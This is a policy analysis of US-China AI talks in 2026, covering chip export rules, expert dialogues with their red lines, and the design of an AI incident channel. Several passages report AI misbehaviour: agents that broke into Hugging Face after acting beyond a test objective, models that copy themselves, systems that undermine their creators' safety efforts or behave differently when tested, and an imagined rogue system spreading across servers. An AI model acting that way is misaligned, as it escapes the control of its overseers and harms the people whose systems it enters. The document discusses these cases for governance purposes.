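On 10 November, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models, the most technical plan of the talks so far. He did not mention Nvidia, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The New York Times reported the same day that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told Trump about the suspicions on the flight to Beijing in May. Reuters could not confirm this. If the report is true, Trump agreed to an AI dialogue with Xi despite knowing of a suspected Chinese spying operation against the most important American chip company. The suspicions became a political problem only when the public learned of them.

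*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after affair with alleged Chinese spy* (Myers and Moran, 2026) reports that the American ambassador to China, David Perdue, called relations "bumpy" on 11 November. Rubio also spoke to the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, at Wang's request. Huang resigned on 12 November. The next day, officials from both countries held the first meeting of their new Board of Trade by video.

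The Commerce Department then released its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of computing power. The unit is "total processing performance", which measures a chip's speed and takes account of the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of these chips. The rule also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

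On 17 November China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to return to consultation. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the coming AI dialogue.

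The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the published accounts, Xi did not mention the rule and said only that disagreements they could not resolve at once "should be managed constructively". Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, interpreted this as a veiled reference to the new measures.

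Both governments soon resumed their complaints. In the week after the summit, Washington announced its plan for 20% tariffs, and on 30 November it published the advisory on China's new decrees. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry issued a statement listing complaints that included the chip rule, the sanctions on AI start-ups and new limits on American investment in China. Global Times' report of the statement does not mention the AI dialogue.

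The State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and Greer's office issued the advisory. The Treasury and the Commerce Department did not take part. In The Straits Times' *US issues advisory saying China is riskier for business*, a former senior official called their absence unusual and said the aim was to gain leverage over China's control of critical minerals. Bessent may have kept the Treasury out to protect his talks with He, but neither department has explained its absence.

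### Whether the content survived

The talks continued at least until Shenzhen. Comparing what Bessent announced before the chip rule with what became public after the summit helps show whether the content of the talks changed.

| Subject | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Public accounts of Shenzhen, 19–20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | The two sides expect to exchange best practices | No mention |
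| Human control | The two sides expect to exchange best practices | Xi: AI should always remain under human control. Bessent: humans should be involved in military decisions |
| Incident channel | The two sides have agreed to establish one | Scope and operation still unclear |

Public mentions of testing stopped, but the chip rule may not be the reason. Bessent had probably meant the officials' session later in the month, and Beijing's silence was not a change, since it had never publicly agreed to compare tests.

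The presidents discussed human control, the easiest subject to agree on without revealing anything about either country's models. Bessent described an understanding on this, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement after the talks included it.

The September talks had about as little technical content as the November talks, which also counts against blaming the tension. Relations were warmer in September, and Washington had not just issued a chip rule, but officials still did not publish a definition of an incident or compare any tests. Tension cannot remove much from talks that have little technical content to begin with, so November doesn't show how it would affect a more advanced exchange.

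The officials' session planned for 27 November would have been a better test, because testing practices were more likely to come up there and it was due in the same week as the tariff announcement. If the governments postponed it, the tariffs are an obvious possible cause, but there is no public evidence either way.

### Alarm about AI as a rival explanation

Political tension may affect what is discussed less than alarm about AI itself does. Officials may take up a danger once an AI system has made it hard to ignore, however tense relations are.

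The order of events in 2026 fits this well. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April because of its hacking ability, and in May Bessent said he wanted to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September, the two governments agreed on an incident channel, and Bessent said uncontrollable agents could be a leading danger. Better relations can explain why officials met, but not why they chose these subjects.

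Alarm is also only a partial explanation. The Geneva talks took place almost two years before Mythos, after a summit that had repaired relations. Alarm over the July break-in led to the promise of a channel, but by late November the two governments had not publicly defined which incidents it would cover.

Kyle Chan of Brookings offered a third explanation in The Straits Times. He said Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve the talks. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough could damage the talks more than a scandal or a tariff could.

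We cannot tell from the record which of these matters most. Since 2024, the governments are known to have discussed AI at length or agreed something about it in person only five times: in Geneva, Lima, Beijing, New York and Washington, with Shenzhen as a possible sixth. All the 2026 meetings took place during a thaw and after an alarming AI event, so we cannot separate the effects of the two. We would learn more from a serious AI incident during a period of bad relations, or from a long friendly period without one.

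Geneva and Shenzhen show that a trade or chip dispute does not always stop AI talks, and what happened in September shows that a friendly summit isn't enough to make them technical. Most plausibly, relations between the two countries affect whether officials meet, while events in AI affect which dangers they name. Neither explains why the talks have consistently had little technical content. Rivalry over AI may explain it, but that rivalry was present at every meeting, so comparing the meetings cannot show its effect.

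### Domestic politics in Washington

Trump's own views limit how far the American side can go. He rejected "globalist" regulation in Shenzhen and, VOA reported, called super intelligence "almost completely good", with some bad elements. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. But Mint relayed a Fox News report from the same day in which Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations.

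These remarks are compatible if Trump accepts some national rules but rejects international ones. Officials could then still tell each other how they test models, since that requires no new rule. Trump would find it much harder to accept a shared standard that companies had to meet.

His administration is also divided over China. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issues export controls, said the chip rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale took this wording as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Bessent had also publicly blamed the Commerce Department for not putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist.

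As a result, Bessent both leads the AI talks with China and runs the department that wrote the rule China objects to. This may protect him at home, because critics cannot easily accuse him of being soft on chips. It probably also makes it harder for He Lifeng to treat the AI talks as separate from the chip dispute.

Congress will add pressure from January, when Democrats take control. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that the party was signalling a push for strict controls on high-end chips. Some Democrats also want tighter limits on AI at home. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

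These two aims could have opposite effects on the talks. Stricter chip controls would give Beijing another grievance, but American rules on testing would give Bessent's officials something more definite to explain and compare than voluntary agreements with companies do.

Congress can also restrict technical exchanges directly. Since 2011, a provision in its spending laws has barred NASA from bilateral cooperation with China without special approval. A similar provision for CAISI could stop American testers from working with Chinese ones even if both presidents wanted them to. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects Congress to complicate policy mainly through hearings and investigations, with the White House still in charge. Congress already has a subject in the Nvidia affair, in which Trump pressed the company's board to reinstate Huang, who was due to testify in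 the first week of December.

### Domestic politics in Beijing

Political pressure on Chinese officials is harder to observe, because China has no opposition party or public hearings like those in Congress. But its official statements show which subjects are sensitive. The Commerce Ministry attributes China's progress in AI to long-term research and domestic innovation, so a Chinese official who discussed copying as a shared problem would undercut that account.

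Beijing also has reasons to keep talking despite the chip rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg in the same report that Chinese officials attribute the latest curbs to divisions within the American administration, which gives them an incentive to protect their relationship with Trump. Chips may also be less useful for bargaining than they were. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, although he has an interest in presenting American controls as harmless to the relationship.

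The drawback of relying on Trump is that the AI dialogue depends, for now, on both presidents wanting it to continue, since it has no published procedure for continuing during a dispute. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued in The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can handle disputes without the presidents.

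## What scientists and scholars discuss when they meet without a mandate

In March 2024, two months before the governments' first AI talks in Geneva, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of things that no AI system should do. They met again that September, in July 2025 and in April 2026. The governments held no further talks devoted to AI over the same two years. The scientists' texts are more detailed than any government readout, but some of their key terms are just as open to interpretation. There is little evidence that officials have used the texts.

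### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-documented exchange is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its conveners are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the meetings and takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Europeans, Canadians and Singaporeans also attend, so the dialogue isn't strictly bilateral. Each of its five meetings produced a joint statement.

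The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes its two most concrete requests, which were that AI developers spend at least a third of their research budget on safety and that governments define red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, including all its copies. The participants did not yet say what the red lines were.

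They did so in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five, and describes the list as incomplete:

1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system should not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The line covers exact copies as well as new systems that are at least about as capable.
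2. **Power seeking.** It should not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. **Assisting weapon development.** It should not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Nor should it breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
4. **Cyberattacks.** It should not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
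5. **Deception.** It should not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

This is much more than officials have published, but a tester could not apply it as it stands because the statement doesn't define "undue" power or set a threshold for "serious" losses. For example, OpenAI's agents plainly carried out a cyberattack on their own when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but without that threshold, a tester could not determine whether they crossed the fourth line.

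Most of the lines also concern what a system can do, while the second concerns what it does. The difference matters in testing. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two openly available models had copied themselves, an American one in 50% of trials and a Chinese one in 90%. The researchers had told the models to do it. Their experiment is good evidence that the models can replicate without human help, but not that they do so without permission. Pan signed the first IDAIS statement after that, in Shanghai in July 2025.

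The signatories knew the lines needed more work and called for methods to make them testable before any system came close to crossing them. They also wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. Neither government has adopted anything like these proposals.

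The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was mostly about institutions. Its statement called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed emergency agreements between countries, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to verify what developers and states say about their AI systems. Futurism observed that the text was clear about what to do but relatively vague about the risks. That criticism is fair of the Venice statement but less so of the series, which had produced the Beijing list six months earlier.

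In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists discussed deception by AI systems. Citing case studies, they wrote that some existing systems already show both the capability and the propensity to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They called for "global verifiable red lines" and an international body to coordinate standards. The discussion was more technical than their earlier warnings about a future danger because it drew on published evidence of a present one.

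The latest meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, produced a statement on cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in English and Chinese. The scientists predicted that groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They recommended that developers let trusted defenders use a dangerous model first, so that they can repair weaknesses, and that governments require screening of orders for synthetic DNA. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, they recommended that developers remove the most dangerous biological material from the training data.

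The English and Chinese versions of the statement differ slightly. In English, states should "commit to prevention efforts", while in Chinese they should commit to making those efforts jointly. The English text gives the stakes as trillions of dollars and millions of lives, and the Chinese text as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These may be translation errors. The difference in how the versions define a non-state actor matters more, because the term is central to the statement. The English footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm working for a government could therefore be a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

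Scientists who have met five times have published two definitions of the same term, and officials will find it at least as hard to agree on one. Bessent has put non-state actors near the top of his list of dangers, but no published text from the official talks defines them.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have discussed AI and national security since October 2019. The participants are mainly scholars, former officials and retired officers. At the start, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side. The two described the work in the magazine Noema in December 2020. The discussions were about which targets should be off limits to weapons that use AI and how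 much human oversight such weapons need.

The group has put much of its effort into defining terms, including in a glossary. This work matters because the two sides use many military AI terms differently. An American may call a weapon "autonomous" if it can select and attack a target without further human input. Chinese diplomats have sometimes used a much narrower definition, under which a weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, nobody can stop it once it has started, and it can learn beyond what its makers expected. The two governments could both promise to ban "autonomous weapons" but agree on almost no weapons that the ban would cover.

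The participants also work through scenarios, which show where a definition fails. Suppose an uncrewed American vessel changes course by itself and rams a Chinese patrol boat. The Chinese side has to decide whether to treat this as an attack, a malfunction or an operator's error, and what it would need to hear from Washington to believe it was a malfunction. An agreed definition of "human control" is little help if it leaves unclear whether a commander who launched the vessel six hours earlier was in control of it. In these exercises, scholars can admit that their own side's answer would be confused, which an official delegate could hardly do.

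Most of this work stays private. Published essays and terms give a sense of the subjects discussed, but not of who changed their mind or which disagreements remain. IDAIS is easier to assess because it publishes a signed statement after every meeting.

Individual participants do publish their own views. In *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, identifies the main shared risks as cybersecurity, biosecurity and misuse by non-state actors. Her list is close to Bessent's, although she rejects the idea of the AI race he is trying to win.

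### Other meetings

Singapore has brought together a larger and more technical group. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) aimed to identify research that scientists broadly agree is valuable, not to set rules. Participants sorted problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. A second exchange followed in May 2026. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including some from Huawei, Fudan University and Zhejiang University. The new edition gives more space to autonomous agents and to how societies can withstand AI failures.

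Rivals can agree on a research agenda more easily than on a limit. A scientist at Huawei can agree that the world needs better tests for AI agents without committing Huawei to run them.

Some of the bilateral contacts have been small. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), all at American policy organisations, travelled to China about two weeks before the May summit to discuss loss of control, meaning AI systems that humans can no longer direct or stop. They write in *Ahead of Beijing*, which gives only the American side, that they came back convinced there was a basis for structured dialogue.

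The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with the knowledge of the White House and the Chinese government. Those meetings produced no public statement, so it is hard to say how technical they were.

### Research collaboration

Some American and Chinese researchers also write papers together outside any organised dialogue. Bucknall and colleagues counted the foreign co-authors of American papers on AI safety. China overtook Britain as the largest source of these co-authors in 2017 and stayed ahead in every later year they counted. However, a large majority of these American papers had no foreign co-author.

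The count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, and no newer count for AI safety is known. It therefore covers almost none of the period after October 2022, when Washington imposed broad controls on AI chips, and none of the period after Beijing reportedly told leading researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. China may still be the largest source, but the count can't show whether collaboration continued after these restrictions.

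Co-authors routinely exchange methods, data and code, and the result is open to everyone. Bucknall and colleagues cite an example from outside safety, deep residual networks, which a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced in 2015. The design made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and developers everywhere adopted it. Governments are wary of this openness because it spreads more capable designs as well as safety methods.

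### Expert and official talks compared

The five levels of technical content, from naming a subject to joint work, apply to the expert exchanges as well.

| | Subjects | Precision (level reached) | Who attends | What they publish | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks | Non-state actors, uncontrollable agents, incidents, human control | Dangers named; one procedure promised | Officials with instructions | Separate readouts | Governments can act on the result |
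| IDAIS | Red lines, deception, cyber and biological misuse | Limits partly defined; procedures proposed | Scientists, company staff, former officials | A joint statement after each meeting | Briefings for officials and executives |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Military AI | Terms defined; scenarios discussed | Scholars, former officials, retired officers | Essays, a glossary | Private briefings |
| Singapore exchanges | Research priorities | Research problems defined | Researchers, company staff, public testing bodies | A joint report | Funders and laboratories may take it up |
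| Co-authored papers | Single research questions | Joint work | Researchers | Methods and results | Anyone can use them |

The gap between the official talks and the expert dialogues is about one level. Experts define things that officials only name, and they suggest procedures, though these remain proposals. If the governments settle the terms of the incident channel, they will go further on that subject than any of the dialogues can. The gap between all the dialogues and ordinary research is larger. People seem to do their most technical work together when they haven't been asked to agree on policy.

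### From expert talks to the nuclear statement of 2024

Supporters of expert dialogues often say that officials later take up their ideas. The best candidate is Biden and Xi's statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. The possible path looks like this:

1. In October 2019 the Brookings–Tsinghua group began to discuss military AI. The participants have said so themselves, and there is no reason to doubt it.
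2. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that humans would stay in control of their nuclear weapons decisions. Washington repeated this in its nuclear strategy that October. These are official documents.
3. In July 2023 Henry Kissinger, by then a private citizen, met Xi in Beijing. According to Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, his discussions with Xi stressed the need for high-level cooperation on AI risks. This is evidence of contact, but not of a proposal about nuclear command.
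4. In November 2023 Biden and Xi met at Woodside. The South China Morning Post had reported that they would make a pledge on AI in nuclear command, but they agreed only to hold talks on AI.
5. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French declaration. The Geneva talks took place later that month.
6. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on the statement in Lima.

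Only timing connects the first and third steps to the last. Siddiqui and colleagues write that Track 2 diplomacy "further advanced" official cooperation, but they support this only by describing meetings and agreements from the same period. The lead author works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS and has an interest in Track 2 diplomacy being seen as effective.

There is better evidence for the steps that officials took on their own. Washington already had the policy in 2022 and publicly asked Beijing to adopt it, so expert talks with Chinese scholars are not needed to explain the American half of the statement. The talks may help explain why China accepted a position it had not taken before. Chinese scholars who had discussed the subject for five years could have told their government that the commitment was harmless, or that the Americans meant it. This is plausible, but no Chinese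 official is known to have said that it happened.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a weaker candidate because its Beijing red line on weapons of mass destruction is about AI that helps people design them and does not cover AI in the decision to launch one.

It may be too early to tell whether the 2024 statement had any influence. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957, and credits Pugwash with influence on several arms control treaties. Noema is not an independent source, because its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting. But historians have found good evidence for some of Pugwash's influence. Matthew Evangelista, notably, did so decades later using Soviet archives and interviews. Similar records of the 2024 statement are not open.

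### Other routes into government

The evidence is better for influence inside China than for influence on agreements between the two countries, because the Chinese case has named people, a sequence of steps and a resulting institution. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the creation of CnAISDA, China's AI safety network, to a small group of Chinese scientists who had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s. Some of China's leading AI figures took part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and signed a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI. According to Carnegie, such figures then used their standing at home to help create the network. The result is a possible partner for American testers, though not an agreement with them.

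IDAIS participants also met senior Chinese officials after both the Beijing and the Shanghai meetings. In Beijing the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI, whose chief executive, Adam Gleave, signed the statement. The officials' own version is not public, and a host can express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

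The organisers' accounts mention no similar meeting with senior American officials. The nearest equivalent was a public event on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, at which Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned of existential risks from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired it, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Sanders has a large audience but plays no part in Trump's China policy. If expert ideas have reached the official talks, they have probably come more often from the Chinese side.

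Similar wording doesn't prove influence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" in July 2026, and the scientists had used much the same language for years. But Chinese regulators had also used it early. In a standard quoted by Wasil and Durgin and issued at the end of February 2024, the Chinese standards committee told companies to be careful with models that can deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. About ten days later, the scientists met in Beijing and put two of those abilities on their list. The regulators may have learned from the scientists' earlier work, or Chinese scientists may have brought the regulators' concerns to the meeting. Most likely, many of the same people were advising both.

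The most direct sign of contact is 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an autumn 2026 commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its writer had spoken to core participants in Track 2 talks and to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It says one likely subject for the November session was a common classification of AI risks, covering what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua group have worked on such questions for years, but the article does not say that the negotiators planned to use their answers.

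### Objections to expert dialogues

Experts who meet without a mandate cannot commit their governments, a limit that even people who spend their careers on such exchanges accept. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan said it "matters a lot" to have an official dialogue with Beijing's backing, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But experts can still do useful work without one. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test a model that behaves differently once it detects a test. Two laboratories could begin such an exchange now without a commitment from either government.

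Many of the same people keep meeting. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* show that 21 of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai had signed an earlier statement. Seven had signed all four statements issued up to then. Bengio and three other IDAIS signatories also co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues on whether such cooperation is wise. Another co-author, Scott Singer, convenes Track 2 dialogues, according to Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

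Repeat attendance helps because people who know each other can skip the introductory speeches, and the IDAIS statements did become more specific. But the participants already agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so their consensus is weak evidence of what a sceptical official in either capital would accept. Including a few people who think the dangers are exaggerated would produce weaker statements, but they would be better evidence of what such officials would accept.

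Critics in Washington worry more that the Chinese participants are closer to their government than the Americans are to theirs, and they are largely right. Fu Ying was a senior diplomat, and two people who signed in Shanghai work for a research academy under the industry ministry. Chinese scholars generally have less freedom than American ones to contradict their government in public.

They have nonetheless signed texts that go beyond Chinese policy. The London statement calls for legally binding rules that would delay the release of dangerous models, and describes this delay as most important for open-weight models. Many leading Chinese companies release their models in this form, so the rules could restrict them more than their American rivals. A delegation there only to repeat Beijing's position would have had good reason to remove that sentence.

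A Chinese scholar's closeness to the state can also be useful. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value government talks on AI safety for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Americans can learn similar things from a well-connected Chinese scholar, who can also carry a message back to the government. But the Americans risk revealing more than they learn, especially when they come from companies with secrets to protect.

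The hardest objection to answer is that people without power can agree easily. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in 2024, and Trump has since revoked one of the most important, Biden's executive order on AI. Still, if the documents already overlapped this much, it is not surprising that scientists could agree on a list of dangers.

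Proposals that would require companies or governments to give something up have made less progress. No major developer is known to have committed a third of its research budget to safety, as the scientists asked in 2023. In September 2025 a wider group of scientists and public figures published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, there is no agreement. Even support for a summary of the science has become political. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), from the newsletter Equitable Futures, reports that China backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under Bengio's leadership, and that the United States declined to.

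The expert dialogues are therefore most useful when the main obstacle is a lack of preparatory work. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event that the two sides lack the data that arms control talks on AI would need. Scientists can help supply that data, and they can draft definitions that officials would otherwise have to write from scratch. Another joint statement is unlikely to change the mind of a government that does not want to be bound.

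## AI incidents and the channel for reporting them

The two governments have agreed to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents but have not said publicly what counts as an incident or how the line would work. Experience with earlier lines suggests that officials are most likely to use it if it carries short written notices between offices that already exchange messages regularly. Even then, a warning could come too late, because companies run most of the AI systems and would have to tell their own government first.

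### What officials have left open

The September 2026 wording promises only a channel for "AI incidents". Bessent has since narrowed this a little. In his 10 November speech he spoke of alerts about serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models.

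A channel limited to US and Chinese models would leave out models from other countries. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, describes a hypothetical case in which China learns that a laboratory in a third country has trained a system that is now making money on stock markets and trying to break into critical infrastructure. Beijing might want to call Washington at once, even though the model is neither Chinese nor American.

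| Question | What officials have said publicly | What they still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | "AI incidents" | A definition, or a list of cases |
| How serious must it be? | Bessent: "serious" | A threshold that a duty officer can apply |
| Who sends and receives? | Nothing | Presidents' offices, civilian duty centres or the militaries |
| How fast? | Bessent: promptly | Minutes, hours or days |
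| What does the message contain? | Nothing | Which facts the sender must give |
| What does the receiver owe? | Nothing | A reply, secrecy, a pause before retaliating |

Officials were due to work out the details in Shenzhen, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), but neither government has published any. Trump also gave no details when he promised "joint guardrails" the day after the summit, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted.

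### Risk grades and reporting rules

The fullest public account of what China may want from the channel is an autumn commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the commentary's writer that time had been very short, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

The commentary proposes grading AI risks first. Officials would then decide which incidents a government must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. The commentary argues that without reports, nobody can build the record of cases needed to see how the risks are changing.

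Bessent has described the channel's purpose differently, as preventing misunderstandings. One channel may not serve both purposes well. A record of cases becomes more useful as it grows, so it should include minor incidents, which can be filed without hurry. But if an emergency line carried minor alarms, its staff would learn to ignore it.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue to develop shared definitions and exchange information routinely, with separate procedures for reporting incidents and for reviewing them afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. It is a good model for reviewing incidents but a poor one for keeping talks going, since Beijing cancelled its meetings after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan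 in 2022.

Chinese officials are already used to grading incidents. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have sorted cybersecurity incidents into four grades and required operators of critical infrastructure to report the more serious ones within an hour. But if the two governments wait to open the channel until they agree on a full set of grades for AI incidents, the delay could last years. They could agree now on a few events that obviously call for a warning and work on the grades later.

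It will be hard to persuade Washington to accept consequences for a missed report. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A penalty would come close to what he rejects. Both governments might accept a milder rule, such as requiring a government that failed to warn the other to explain why at the next session.

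### Four possible definitions

Existing definitions and proposals suggest four ways to say what an AI incident is:

1. An event in which an AI system causes harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a definition of this kind in 2024. It covers injuries, disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to property, whether the AI system causes them directly or indirectly.
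2. An event in which people lose control of an AI system. The Chinese commentary gives models that run out of control or escape as its example.
3. An event involving AI that threatens national security. The Americans proposed a line for such events in New York in September, according to Kahn (2026), in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*.
4. An event involving AI that the other government could mistake for a deliberate attack. No official has proposed this wording for AI, but it follows the accidents agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.

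The table applies each definition to five hard cases.

| Case | Harm | Loss of control | National security | Could pass for an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a company's model | Not until someone does harm with it | Unclear, because the model did not escape by itself | Yes | No |
| Criminals use AI to break into a foreign hospital | Yes, if they disrupt it | No | Perhaps | Yes, if they hide who they are |
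| An agent acts outside its instructions | Only if it does harm | Yes | Depends on where it goes | Yes, if it enters the other country's systems |
| Trading programs set off a market crash | Yes, once someone shows that AI was the cause | No, if each program did as instructed | Perhaps | Only if a government suspects manipulation |
| Testers find that a model can help design a pathogen | No | No | Yes | No |

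Defining an incident by the harm it causes works badly for warnings. Under such a definition, an AI agent's intrusion into a power grid is not an incident until it does damage, although a warning would help most before then. The OECD uses the term "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm, but governments would have far too many reports to make if they had to include hazards. Establishing the cause of harm can also take a long time. American regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading helped to send share prices down and up again within minutes.

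Defining an incident as a loss of control comes closer to what worries both governments, but whether an event qualifies depends on the system's instructions. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, the agents behind the break-in of July 2026 were working towards a testing objective set by people, and acted on their own once they were outside the test environment. A company could describe such an event as a loss of control or as a badly designed test. The definition also excludes criminal use in which the model follows its instructions.

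The United States and China define "national security" differently. China views AI risks partly in terms of regime and party security, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes, so it could treat a chatbot that spreads forbidden political content as a threat. Washington would certainly treat the theft of a frontier model as a threat, but it might suspect China of the theft and would be unlikely to want to report it to Beijing.

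The fourth definition suits an emergency line best because it requires the sender to judge how an event looks to the other government, which is what a warning is meant to influence. It excludes the stolen model and the dangerous ability found in testing, but officials could raise both at a regular session of the dialogue, since neither forces the other government to react within minutes.

The channel should probably cover both events that the other government could mistake for an attack and events in which an AI system is spreading across borders and its operator can't stop it. Covering only the first kind would leave a serious gap, because a system that copies itself onto servers around the world could do great damage without looking like an attack by anyone.

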